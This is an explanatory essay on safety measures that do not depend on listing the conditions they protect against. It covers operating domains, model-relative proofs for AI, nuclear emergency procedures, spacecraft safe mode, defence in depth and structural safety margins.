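# Safety measures that do not depend on listing the conditions they protect against

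## Operating domains, proofs of safety and the conditions they leave out

Safety engineers usually list the conditions a machine will meet and the events that could harm it, then design, test or prove the machine safe against that list. A smaller group of defences responds to an excess load, a lost function or a dangerous state, even if nobody foresaw the cause. Examples include a beam thicker than any expected load requires, a store of portable pumps and generators at a nuclear plant, and a driverless car that pulls over and stops when it cannot go on. Older industries have long relied on such defences. They are also relevant to AI, because some researchers want to equip AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, and such a proof holds only under its stated conditions.

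### Operating domains and design bases

An operating domain is the stated set of conditions for which engineers designed a system, tested it or proved it safe. The idea is most developed in automated driving, where it is usually called the operational design domain, or ODD. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, reproduces the standard definition from SAE International, an engineers' association. It defines the domain as the operating conditions for which the makers of a driving automation system specifically designed it. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic and road.

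Another glossary, Standardland's *ODD*, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a set area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour (about 11 metres per second). Adding a road type and a weather limit gives a small but complete domain, such as that of a driverless shuttle that runs only on the residential streets of one district, by day, at up to 25 mph, when there is no rain or snow.

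The manufacturer draws up this list. Under the European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, as Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, the manufacturer declares the domain and chooses how to define it, but has to justify the choice to the approval authority. Approval then certifies the vehicle inside that domain, and adding a new location means amending the approval, possibly with further tests. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle remains under safe control even in untested conditions, so long as they may occur in the declared domain. Much of this duty does not apply outside the domain, and the authority disregards any of the regulation's standard test scenarios that fall there.

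Such declarations will soon matter in more places. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, which set common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The nuclear industry's counterpart to the operating domain is the design basis, the set of events a plant must be built to withstand. It typically includes an earthquake up to a stated strength, a flood up to a stated height, and internal accidents such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe. Engineers call anything worse, or different in kind, "beyond design basis". An operating domain limits where a machine may work, so a shuttle can in principle stay parked when it snows. A nuclear plant has to survive the events in its design basis because it cannot avoid an earthquake, and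 its fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. In both cases, the safety demonstration covers only the listed conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that deciding which properties of the environment to assume is often the most difficult and error-prone part of building the case for trusting aircraft controls and similar critical systems. That part of their paper describes conventional systems without AI.

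### What a proof of safety covers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the proposal to give AI systems proofs of safety in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object to current practice because testers can search a system for months and still miss a serious flaw. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how the system's actions change them. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. The set can contain more than one distribution because some uncertainties, such as those about human behaviour, have no defensible probability. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For a car, it might be a ranked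 list of rules in which not hitting people outranks keeping to the lane. The *verifier* establishes how well the system meets the specification. At its strongest, it produces a proof that a simple program can check. Failing that, it may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that becomes exact with unlimited computing time.

The specification ψ maps the system's policy π (its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed) and the world model m to a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this number, ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a range that people have agreed to accept.

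That calculation includes only m, not the real street. This is what Dalrymple and colleagues mean when they describe a guarantee as holding "relative to the world model". If the world model correctly describes how the surroundings behave, then the system meets its safety specification, with the stated probability. Such a guarantee is called a model-relative guarantee. Even a proof that the chance of failure is exactly zero establishes this only for m.

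The model can be correct without predicting each event, as long as whatever happens lies within the range it allows. A modeller who cannot predict a pedestrian's movements can have the model allow for walking in any direction at any speed up to some maximum, and have the verifier check every case. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend deliberately overestimating the range of possible events in this way wherever feasible.

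Suppose the shuttle's world model contains three assumptions. On a street with no rain or snow, the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 6 metres per second every second. They begin to act within half a second of the sensors detecting an obstacle. The sensors detect any stationary obstacle at least 30 metres away. The specification is that the shuttle never hits a stationary obstacle. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. At 11.2 metres per second, the shuttle travels at most 5.6 metres during the delay and about 10.5 metres while braking, or about 16 metres in all. This is less than 30 metres, so the specification holds if the three assumptions do.

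Now a lorry leaks diesel along one of the streets on a dry, bright morning. If the spill halves the braking to 3 metres per second in each second, the shuttle needs between 26 and 27 metres and still stops in time. If the braking drops to 1.5, it needs about 47 metres and hits whatever is in the road. The proof is consistent with both outcomes, because a collision would refute it only if all three assumptions had held, and the braking assumption did not hold on the diesel. The theorem remains true, but it does not establish whether anybody gets hurt.

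This is harder to find than a mistake in the proof. A reviewer can find a mistake by checking the proof line by line, but the same check won't reveal the diesel, because every line is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues know that a world model can be wrong. Their definition requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and they want it to include an estimate of its own unreliability. They also reply to critics that every route to safe AI depends on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply, because anyone can read the figure of 6 in the shuttle's model and ask what might make it false, and a reader can't do that with a neural network trained on a million miles of video. But the people who write the model have to make sure it is complete, because the verifier takes the model as given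 and cannot detect that something is missing from it.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only a narrow class of properties, those that relate a system's outputs to its inputs, such as whether a program always returns its list in alphabetical order. Whether a person gets hurt depends on what the output does to the world, so a proof about that needs some account of the world.

Making proofs easier to produce will not cover the conditions they leave out either. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme to have AI systems produce formal proofs in bulk. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, its director, Ammann, argues that as proving gets easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully.

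### Three ways out of a domain

A system can leave its operating domain by exceeding a listed limit, by encountering an unlisted value of a listed attribute, or by encountering a condition whose attribute nobody listed. Which of these happens determines whether anything on board can detect the departure.

Designers prepare for a listed limit to be exceeded, as when dusk falls on the shuttle, snow begins, or a flood at a nuclear plant rises above the height in the design basis. Because the limit is on the list, engineers can fit an instrument to monitor it and decide beforehand what should happen when it is exceeded. The vocabulary shared by SAE and the International Organization for Standardization calls this event an "ODD exit". iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* gives the example of a feature that drives only in dense motorway traffic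 and needs a human driver to take over once the traffic clears. Under the European rules, approval authorities also check scenarios in which a vehicle reaches the boundary of its domain. An exit can still cause harm, and the instrument may fail, but people know which condition to look for.

An unlisted value is harder to handle. Suppose the shuttle's software sorts the weather into dry, rain and snow, and volcanic ash falls. The system is monitoring the right attribute but has no category for ash, so its classifier will pick one of the three labels, perhaps "dry". The usual remedy is a default rule. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) distinguishes restrictive from permissive definitions of a domain. In the ordinary sense of those terms, a restrictive definition excludes whatever it does not expressly allow, and a permissive one includes whatever it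 does not expressly exclude. Under a restrictive definition, a shuttle whose classifier had a fourth label, "other", would treat the ash as a reason to stop.

That remedy does not work for unlisted attributes. The shuttle's domain covers streets, speed, light and weather, but has no entry for substances spilled on the road. Read literally, a restrictive default would exclude the spill, but it would also exclude every real street, since each has endless features that no list mentions, such as the colour of the front doors, a new bench or the smell from a bakery. Nearly all of these are harmless, and a vehicle that stopped for every unlisted attribute would never move. To stop only for the dangerous ones, it would need to know which those were, and the list was meant to supply that knowledge.

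The other protections fail at the same time. Under University of York guidance on assuring autonomous vehicles, developers should show that a vehicle works safely within its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. With the diesel, the detection step fails. It is daytime, the street is in the right district, the speed is legal and the sky is clear, so every check passes even though the guarantee no longer holds. No sensor checks for the attribute, no tester varied it, and nobody has a figure for how often it occurs.

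A gap of this kind can even produce misleading evidence of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose perception software cannot detect white trucks against clouds. The car's model of its surroundings therefore contains no such trucks, so it predicts that the sensors will report none, and they do. The match between prediction and observation suggests that all is well until the car hits a truck.

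The world also changes while people lengthen the list. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a car that has driven a million miles without its test driver intervening. One might infer from this a failure rate for the same operating domain. But if human drivers become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them, the inference may no longer hold, even though the road, speed, weather and light are unchanged. Here, deploying the system creates the new condition. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the same of powerful AI generally, and advise developers to assume that conditions will drift away from those they tested in.

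The line between an unlisted value and an unlisted attribute is not sharp. If the shuttle's engineers had written an entry for "road surface" with the values dry, wet and icy, the diesel would have been an unlisted value, and an "other" label might have caught it. Longer and better-organised lists can therefore help, and standards bodies are working on them. The international specification described in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* sets out a hierarchy of static and dynamic attributes from which manufacturers can define a domain. A shared hierarchy makes a manufacturer less likely to forget something the industry already knows about, but it cannot supply an attribute that nobody in the industry has thought of before an accident reveals it.

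An unlisted condition is a circumstance that matters to safety but is not listed in the operating domain as either allowed or excluded. When one arises, the proof no longer applies, the monitors may report nothing unusual, and the system keeps operating as if it were still within its domain.

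## What it means for a defence not to depend on a list

On the street with the spilled diesel, a defence tied to the listed limits would not have started. A different rule might have helped, such as one that slows the shuttle to 3 metres per second, a jogging pace, whenever its brakes slow it noticeably less than the software commanded. At that speed, it travels 1.5 metres during the half-second delay. Even if the diesel cuts the braking to 1.5 metres per second each second, the shuttle needs only 3 more metres to stop, well inside its sensors' 30-metre range. It would still stop within that range with about a tenth of that braking, whether diesel, ice, wet leaves or worn pads had caused the loss.

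A rule like this is a cause-independent measure. People can state when it should start and what counts as success without naming causes. More precisely, a defence is cause-independent with respect to a set of variables describing the system's condition if any two events that produce the same values lead to the same response and the same result. Here the variables are the commanded and actual braking, the speed, and the distance to the obstacle. We can test this by replacing the diesel with ice, keeping the readings the same, and seeing whether the defence still starts and still works.

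A defence can pass one half of the test and fail the other. An emergency generator in a basement starts whenever the mains supply fails, whatever the reason. But it works only if whatever cut the supply did not also flood the basement, so an accurate description of when it works has to mention floods. A taxi firm that keeps its cars in the garage when snow is forecast has the opposite problem. A parked car won't run anyone over, whatever the weather, but the rule applies only when the forecast is for snow.

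The shuttle's rule still depends on its sensors covering the 30 metres ahead. It also depends on the software detecting poor braking in time, which it can do only by braking. If the first hard stop on the diesel comes at full speed, the shuttle needs 47 metres to stop and the rule takes effect too late.

### Four substitutes for a cause

Engineers who describe a defence without naming a cause have mostly referred instead to the amount of hazard present, the size of a deviation, a lost function, or the state of the system.

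Inherent safety, which the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz championed in the process industries from the 1970s, means reducing the amount of hazard. A factory that stores one tonne of a toxic liquid instead of fifty can release at most one tonne, however the leak begins. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of fire, where designers can either remove the fuel and the sources of ignition or add a system to put fires out, which could itself fail. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, likewise prefer designs without points of hazard to designs that need controls for them, and complain that AI research neglects the option. The approach is limited because the hazard is often what makes the thing useful, as with the hot fuel a reactor needs to produce electricity.

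The other three leave the hazard in place. A safety margin, such as the thicker beam, allows for the size of an excess load. Coping capability, such as the portable pumps, replaces a lost function. A fallback, such as the driverless car's stop, responds to the state of the system.

| Kind | Described in terms of | When it starts | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent safety | Amount of hazard present | Always in place | The amount present is too small to do serious harm |
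| Safety margin | Size of a deviation | Always in place | The demand stays below the point of failure |
| Coping capability | A lost function | The normal means stop working | Equipment and people survive and restore the function in time |
| Fallback | State of the system | A measured state crosses a limit | The simpler behaviour is safe from that state |

The right-hand column holds the assumptions that remain once the causes are gone.

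### Control rooms after Three Mile Island

Nuclear operators tried both approaches, switching from one to the other after an accident. Emergency procedures in the 1970s were event-based. The crew worked out which accident was happening, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater, and then opened the procedure written for it. This works if somebody has written a procedure for the accident and the crew identifies it correctly.

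On 28 March 1979, a mechanical malfunction began an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and human errors made it much worse, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and should have closed once the reactor shut down and the pressure fell. Rosztoczy's *Root Causes of the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how it stuck open, and the plant was losing its cooling water. But the instrument operators used to judge how much water the system held showed a rising level. In the usual account, given in Samsinn Wikis' *Operating experience*, the crew took the reading to mean there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and the fuel was damaged over the next hours. Their procedures associated a high level with a different kind of accident.

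In *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation* (1981), Corcoran, Porter and colleagues thought it unwise to concentrate on the obvious remedy, a better procedure for a stuck valve, because the next serious threat would be different. They pointed out that a plant's safety evaluation predicts the outcome of an event from what started it, the plant's design, the plant's condition at the time, and what the operators do. If any of these differs from what the analysts assumed, the prediction deserves less confidence.

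One proposal is for nuclear reactor operators to maintain a set of safety functions instead of relying on identifying the accident. It lists ten functions, which protect the core from melting, keep the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) intact, prevent indirect releases of radioactivity, and maintain the supporting services the others depend on. Designers generally provide at least two ways of carrying out each function. An operator who cannot identify the accident can therefore still check whether water is carrying heat away from the core and, if not, try another way of getting water there.

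The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up the approach in *Task HF4*, which aimed to develop procedures that operators could use to control an upset without first diagnosing the event that started it. The International Atomic Energy Agency justified it on the practical grounds that crews should be able to respond at once, without spending time on diagnosis or relying on memorised responses. For boiling-water reactors, the owners' shared emergency procedures start from instrument readings. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, these procedures are not limited to accidents that analysts have postulated, and they also cover sequences with a very small calculated probability. Separate procedures for design-basis events remain in use alongside them.

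An early objection came from Wood-Leaver and Associates, a contractor that reviewed the new guidelines in *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*. It accepted that the guidelines could work in theory, but warned that when operators watch only a few functions or symptoms, quite different accidents can look alike, and the crew may reach an ambiguous diagnosis and respond badly. In terms of the definition above, the chosen variables may not contain enough information to determine the right action. The reviewers' remedy was to work systematically through possible accident sequences and check that the guidance led to a good response in each, so testing the procedure still required a list of accidents, even though using it did not.

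That seems a reasonable use of a list. The procedure may still handle a sequence that the reviewers overlook, whereas under event-based procedures the crew would have had no procedure for it. Corcoran and colleagues note, however, that each way of carrying out a function still depends on physical conditions: which equipment is running, and whether variables such as pressure and temperature remain within the range its designers intended.

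### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft millions of kilometres away may have to deal with a fault before anybody on Earth hears about it. The common solution is a response called "safing", which puts the spacecraft into a protective state called safe mode. NASA's *Fault Protection*, a guide to design practice, describes safing as a general-purpose response that many different on-board fault checks can start. It is meant to provide a safe state for the hardware, a working radio link for receiving commands and, with some exceptions for specific failures, a link for sending data back. To do this, the spacecraft abandons its stored sequence of activities and switches off everything non-essential.

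One of the related checks, the undervoltage response, is meant to protect the craft from a short circuit or an overload, but it does not depend on identifying either cause. The hardware measures only whether the power supply has fallen below a set value for a set time. If it has, the power system disconnects the non-essential equipment and signals the command system. A solar panel that failed in a way no designer had imagined would produce the same signal and the same response.

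Tangermann (2026), in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*, reports that in November 2026 a software fault cut short the engine burn meant to put the European-Japanese probe BepiColombo into orbit around Mercury. When controllers regained contact after a planned gap, they found the probe in safe mode, which the European Space Agency describes as "ceasing all non-essential activities when it encounters unexpected conditions". The burn had achieved about 77 per cent of its planned change in velocity, enough for Mercury's gravity to capture the probe, and the teams on the ground could investigate with the spacecraft intact.

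The response works because a spacecraft with power, a tolerable temperature and a radio link can usually wait in a quiet state. The clearest exception is arrival at a planet. If the burn had ended too early for capture, a healthy probe would have flown past. A reactor can't wait in the same way because its fuel is still hot, and its operators have to keep cooling it.

### Anticipation and resilience

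The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the wider argument against trying to list every danger. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written within days of the Three Mile Island accident, he contrasted anticipation with resilience, which he defined as the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur. His later book, as quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, describes anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage.

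He opposed too much anticipation partly because of its cost. The evils that might happen are endless compared with those that have happened, and ruling them out one at a time uses up resources that people would need to respond to the one nobody ruled out. He also thought that heavy precautions favour large organisations, which respond to a surprise uniformly and perhaps wrongly. He recommended that a country use a variety of energy sources and not depend on solar or nuclear power alone. Solar power might prove vulnerable to a change in climate, for example, and nuclear power could then make up the shortfall. He would guard in advance only against the most likely or most dangerous evils.

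Resilience works only if something is left after the harm occurs. Wildavsky conceded in the letter that relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argues that learning from error is usually the better strategy but accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. Trial and error is of little use when the first error could make another attempt impossible.

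Cause-independent measures do not fit neatly on either side of his contrast between anticipation and resilience. Somebody who buys a spare pump anticipates that cooling may stop but leaves open why, and buys it in advance to help with recovery afterwards. Resilience is also a broader idea than cause-independence. The OECD uses the word for the ability to prepare for disruptions, cope with them, recover, and adapt to new conditions, which describes a whole organisation or society. A spare pump can help an organisation cope with a disruption but not adapt to new conditions.

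Kroll and colleagues question whether surprise is the main problem. They argue that the risks behind Chernobyl, Bhopal, Fukushima and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were well known, and that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. This weakens the case for cause-independent measures that rests on disasters being unforeseeable. It also gives another reason for such measures, since a store of pumps can help against a danger that managers ignored as well as one they never imagined. But managers who ignore a warning may also neglect the pumps, and Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations do not value maintenance highly.

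### Two views of defence in depth

Engineers often guard against surprises with redundancy or defence in depth. Redundancy means having more than one way to do the same job. It protects against independent breakdowns, but a common cause can disable every copy at once. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the emergency diesel generators started at all six reactors after the earthquake. About 40 minutes later the tsunami arrived and left five of the six reactors without any alternating-current power, according to the NRC report that Cunningham quotes in *Considerations of Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision Making*. The surviving generator was air-cooled.

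Defence in depth uses several layers of protection so that safety never depends on one alone. The NRC defines these layers as independent and redundant, and includes physical barriers, access controls and emergency response among them. Any one layer may still depend on a list. For example, an emergency cooling system sized for a particular set of pipe breaks is a layer of defence in depth but is not cause-independent.

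The question of how many layers are enough became pressing in the 1990s, when American regulators began to rely more on probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, analysts trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how often each would occur. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter to the head of the NRC, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that officials were using arbitrary appeals to defence in depth to put off changes that the risk analyses supported. An attached paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers distinguished two schools of thought.

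Structuralists derive the layers by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?", without asking why it would fail or how probable that is. They require a containment and an emergency plan, however unlikely analysts think it is that either will be needed. Rationalists begin with numerical targets, such as a maximum frequency of core damage, use risk assessment to show that the plant meets them, and then add defences to make up for uncertainty in the analysis, including the possibility that the model is incomplete. The committee illustrated the difference with a plant whose core would suffer damage once in 10,000 years of operation and whose containment would fail in about half of those accidents. Judged by average estimates, the plant generally satisfied the NRC's safety goal, but if those estimates were too uncertain, it might need a better containment to have enough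 defence in depth. Under the same reasoning, a very safe reactor could conceivably be licensed with no containment.

Sorensen and colleagues had evidence that the structuralist approach, as it stood, had led in some cases to excessive burdens and had missed some significant accident sequences until risk assessment revealed them. Their example of a missed sequence is a leak at the junction between the high-pressure reactor cooling system and a connected low-pressure system, which can let radioactive water escape outside the containment. Structuralists had asked what would happen if each barrier failed, but this accident bypasses a barrier. A list of barriers can leave out a path between them, just as a list of events can leave out an event.

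Their compromise was to keep the structuralist view for the main lines of defence and use the rationalist one for the details beneath. They expected rationalism to provide the stronger foundation eventually, once risk models could treat most of the phenomena that matter, but that condition is the weak point. The committee admitted that analysts cannot calculate every uncertainty, and suggested setting the limit on the calculable part low enough to leave room for the rest. But the size of the calculable part does not indicate the size of the rest. The shuttle's engineers could know its braking on a dry road to within one per cent and still never have thought of diesel. The committee's proposal for known omissions was sounder. Fire risk assessments left out the effects of smoke, so regulators could require barriers against it.

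The rationalist reason for defence in depth now appears in American regulation. The 2026 version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense in depth* section requires the plants it covers to compensate for uncertainties in their safety analysis, including limits in knowledge and modelling. How much defence in depth is enough remains a matter of judgement. In 2012 an NRC task force found that, after decades of use, there was still no guidance on this.

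### Unlisted causes, unlisted harms and some hard cases

All these measures work without a list of causes, but they still require someone to specify the harm. Reactor crews, for example, know that they must prevent a melted core. AI researchers have also studied the reverse, an agent that avoids making large changes to its surroundings so that its designers need not list every change that would be bad. Such a low-impact agent might spare a vase that nobody told it to protect. But it can still fail when a cause has been left out, because it has to predict its own effects, normally from a model of its surroundings. If that model does not include diesel, the agent will misjudge its stopping distance as badly as the shuttle did.

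A fire sprinkler meets the first half of the definition. Heat at the ceiling breaks a small bulb and releases the water, whether a cigarette or a faulty cable started the fire. It only partly meets the second half, because water spreads burning oil and reacts violently with some burning metals, so the success condition has to exclude those fires by name. That exclusion matters a great deal in a kitchen with deep fryers, though hardly at all in an ordinary office.

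A virus scanner that works from signatures (patterns taken from known malicious programs) depends on a list of causes. A program that stops any process found encrypting thousands of files in a minute does not need to recognise the malicious program, though it will sometimes stop a legitimate process. An offline copy of the files depends even less on the cause of the damage, because it allows recovery from a virus, a fire or a careless deletion, provided the same event did not destroy or corrupt the copy.

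The dead-man switch on a train applies the brakes when the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. It responds to the release whatever the cause, so it covers sleep, a heart attack and a fall from the cab. But it detects only pressure on the control, so it does not brake when an unconscious driver's leg still presses the pedal or when an alert driver misreads a signal. Stopping is also not always right, for instance in a tunnel that is on fire.

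Independence therefore comes in degrees, and each of these defences has its own list of functions, states or variables. This list is usually much shorter than a list of causes. Corcoran and colleagues needed ten entries for a whole nuclear plant. It is also easier to complete, because designers can work out from the machine what must keep running, while the causes that might stop it can come from anywhere in the outside world. Designers can still leave out a function, or choose an instrument that misrepresents it, as the water-level reading did at Three Mile Island.

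## Safety margins

A safety margin requires listing less than most of these defences do, often only a single variable. The shuttle's spare stopping distance was enough when a diesel spill halved its braking, although nobody had thought of diesel. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, builders have added extra strength as a safety margin since at least antiquity, and the first explicit numerical factors date from the 1860s.

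### The factor of safety and the reliability index

The factor of safety is the load at which a structure fails divided by the largest load its designers expect. According to *Safe Design*, engineers who build a bridge with a factor of 2 calculate that it can resist twice the maximum load it will meet in practice.

Suppose a beam can carry 300 kilonewtons on average and bears an average load of 200. Its factor of safety, measured on averages, is 1.5. Both figures vary, because steel differs between batches and loads differ between days. Suppose they vary independently and follow the normal bell curve, with a standard deviation of 30 for the capacity and 40 for the load. Capacity minus load then averages 100, with a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50. The *reliability index* is that average divided by that standard deviation, here 100/50 = 2. The beam fails when the difference is below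 zero, which is two standard deviations below its average. A normally distributed quantity falls that low about 2.3 per cent of the time, so the beam has about a 2.3 per cent chance of failing. A real building would need a much higher index.

Suppose something nobody foresaw adds 20 to the average load. The average difference drops to 80, the index drops to 1.6, and the chance of failure more than doubles, to about 5.5 per cent. The beam still holds about 94 times in 100. The result is the same whether the extra 20 comes from a rooftop garden or rain-soaked insulation, or if rust takes 20 off the average capacity instead. The margin therefore protects against a given reduction in the difference between capacity and load, whatever causes it.

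However, an unexpected load reduces the margin. An extra load of 50 raises the chance of failure to about 16 per cent, and an extra load of 100 raises it to 50 per cent.

### Causes that bypass the margin

A safety margin protects against an unforeseen cause only if the cause acts through the variable that has the margin. Suppose the beam is part of a bridge, and the river washes away the gravel under one of the piers. The bridge falls even though the beam has not broken, and a beam twice as thick would not have prevented this. The calculated 2.3 per cent does not include this risk.

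Fatigue and fire are less clear-cut. Lorries that each weigh far less than the beam can carry may still crack it over the years. A thicker beam will usually crack later, but how much later depends on the welds and the number of lorries, and neither appears in the index. Steel weakens as it heats, so a beam that carries two-thirds of its cold capacity can lose a third of its strength before it gives way, which delays its collapse in a fire. An engineer has to account for temperature to calculate the delay, because the figures of 300 and 200 are for a cold beam.

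Engineers keep separate margins for separate ways of failing, such as bending, buckling and cracking, but this list can also have gaps. *Safety Factors* names five things the factors are meant to compensate for: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error in design or calculation. A factor protects against an unknown mechanism only if extra strength happens to help. A stronger beam helps against fatigue, which gets worse with stress, but not against a river washing away the soil under a pier.

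### Factors or probabilities

Calculating the index of 2 required two standard deviations as inputs. Engineers can get these from measurements for loads they know about, such as traffic or snow, but they cannot measure the spread of a load that nobody has thought of.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, want engineers to keep both probabilistic risk assessment and safety factors. They find probabilistic risk assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves. But they think the uncertainties in most applications are too large for it to yield an objective probability of failure. They regard safety factors as indispensable for dangers to which no one can assign a meaningful probability.

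The usual reply is that a factor of safety does not show how safe a structure is. If both standard deviations in the example were half as large, the factor would still be 1.5, but the index would be 4 and the chance of failure about 3 in 100,000. The original beam is about 700 times more likely to fail, despite having the same factor. Thorburn and MacArthur raised a related complaint when European codes began to rely on partial safety factors, which are separate factors for each kind of load and material. They thought too much emphasis on these factors disguised the real risk, because gross errors in design or construction posed the greatest danger to the public.

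*Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers generally do not learn how much reserve strength their structures have, because most structures never collapse. Designers of pipe networks and weirs, by contrast, can observe fairly easily how these perform.

Some of the reserve is unintentional. According to *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a project description from the Technical University of Munich, design codes use simple models whose simplifications often err on the safe side. The project aims to reveal this "hidden safety" and find the best trade-off between safety and the cost of materials. That makes sense for known loads, where unnecessary material only adds cost. But the same reserve also covers loads that nobody listed, and a calculation that leaves those loads out will always show the reserve to be unnecessary. Doorn and Hansson have the stronger case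 on this point, but their argument does not settle how large the factor should be. If a danger cannot be given a meaningful probability, probability theory cannot show whether 1.5 is enough or 3 is wasteful, and engineers rely on what has worked so far.

Engineers can also assign a probability to what their analysis leaves out. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues use a single probability to represent unexpected loads, unknown failure modes and gross errors together. They take it as given and look for the number and size of structural members that minimise the total cost, including the expected cost of failure. The probability is largely a guess, but other engineers can see it and argue about it, and they can use the method to compare adding a member with thickening the existing ones. According to *Reliability based structural design*, a Bayesian analysis, in which probabilities express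 degrees of belief, should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty. In practice, engineers still use other concepts as well, such as designing for robustness.

### What surveys of collapses found

A good deal of evidence supports Thorburn and MacArthur's point about gross errors. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) collects earlier surveys of structural failures. In Walker's survey, 90 per cent of failures had main causes that larger safety factors could not have counteracted. The largest group, 36 per cent, occurred because engineers misjudged the loading or how the structure would behave. Another 13 per cent came from faulty erection. Larger factors could have helped with the remaining 10 per cent, which Walker attributed to poor materials or workmanship (4 per cent), inaccurate design assumptions (3) and foreseeable deterioration (3). Unfavourable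 variation in the loads, the textbook reason for having a safety factor, accounted for none of the failures.

The survey found no collapses caused by ordinary variation in loads, which is what we should expect if the existing factors of safety are large enough for that variation. A survey of collapses leaves out structures that stood because of their margins, such as a roof that survived a record snowfall. The result is evidence against making the factors larger, but it does not show that engineers could do without them.

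The same caution reconciles Walker's result with the claim that safety factors compensate for human error. The margin can cover a small mistake in a calculation, but collapses come from large ones. In 2003, roof trusses fell at an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, two weeks after it opened. They were carrying about 50 kilograms of snow per square metre and were designed for 200. The failure began in a joint that had only 7 of its 33 steel dowels. If the dowels shared the load equally, the joint had about a fifth of its intended strength, and a safety factor of nearly 5 would have been needed just to make up for the missing dowels. The same winter, two main trusses fell at the Ballerup Arena in Denmark with no snow on the roof, after multiple errors in the structural analysis.

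Matousek and Schneider examined 723 cases of damage and asked whether anybody had considered the influence that started it. Nobody had in 26 per cent of the cases. People had considered it incorrectly in another 26 per cent, considered it insufficiently in 16 per cent, and considered it and accepted the risk in 22 per cent. In the rest, the investigators could not tell. The first group comes closest to the unlisted condition, so roughly a quarter of the cases began with something missing from the list, and considerably more began with something on it.

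Frühwald and colleagues surveyed 127 failures of timber structures. They attributed 41.5 per cent to poor or absent design against mechanical loads, and only 4.4 per cent to loads above those foreseen in the building regulations. They warn that such figures are incomplete and biased, since the people involved often have an interest in concealing facts. Investigators also tend to find the errors they know best. Factory manufacturing errors accounted for 16.7 per cent of the cases supplied by a Swedish testing institute with expertise in wood quality, against 5.4 per cent overall. The researchers also believe that after the snowy winter of 2005–2006, some collapses in Germany and Austria went uninvestigated because people immediately blamed the snow.

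Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Structural failure in large-span timber structures* (2018), an analysis of 230 cases, links most of them to planning errors and describes heavy snow as the trigger, but not the cause, of some collapses. Terwel (2014), in *Structural safety*, attributes 80 to 85 per cent of structural failures to inadequate design and construction processes.

### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

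An engineer can also apply a margin to the calculated probability of an accident, in case the calculation has left something out. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2016), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, tried to work out how large this margin should be. They divided the total chance of losing a vehicle or crew into the part from known risks, which a good risk assessment would include, and the part from risks that are unknown or underappreciated when a system enters service.

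After the two fatal Space Shuttle accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, analysts built a risk model and applied it backwards to every launch. Replacing its figures for the two accident types with the lower ones in the current assessment gives a reconstruction of what a careful analyst would have calculated before the accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the risk in the full model was about five times the reconstructed estimate. By the 87th flight, it was about three times the estimate. In 1982, engineers had judged the chance of losing a crew to be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight, whereas it was between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90 in the full models of 2003 to 2010.

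New risks also arose. To comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, and debris then struck the orbiter far more often. In the model, the total risk rises by about 80 per cent.

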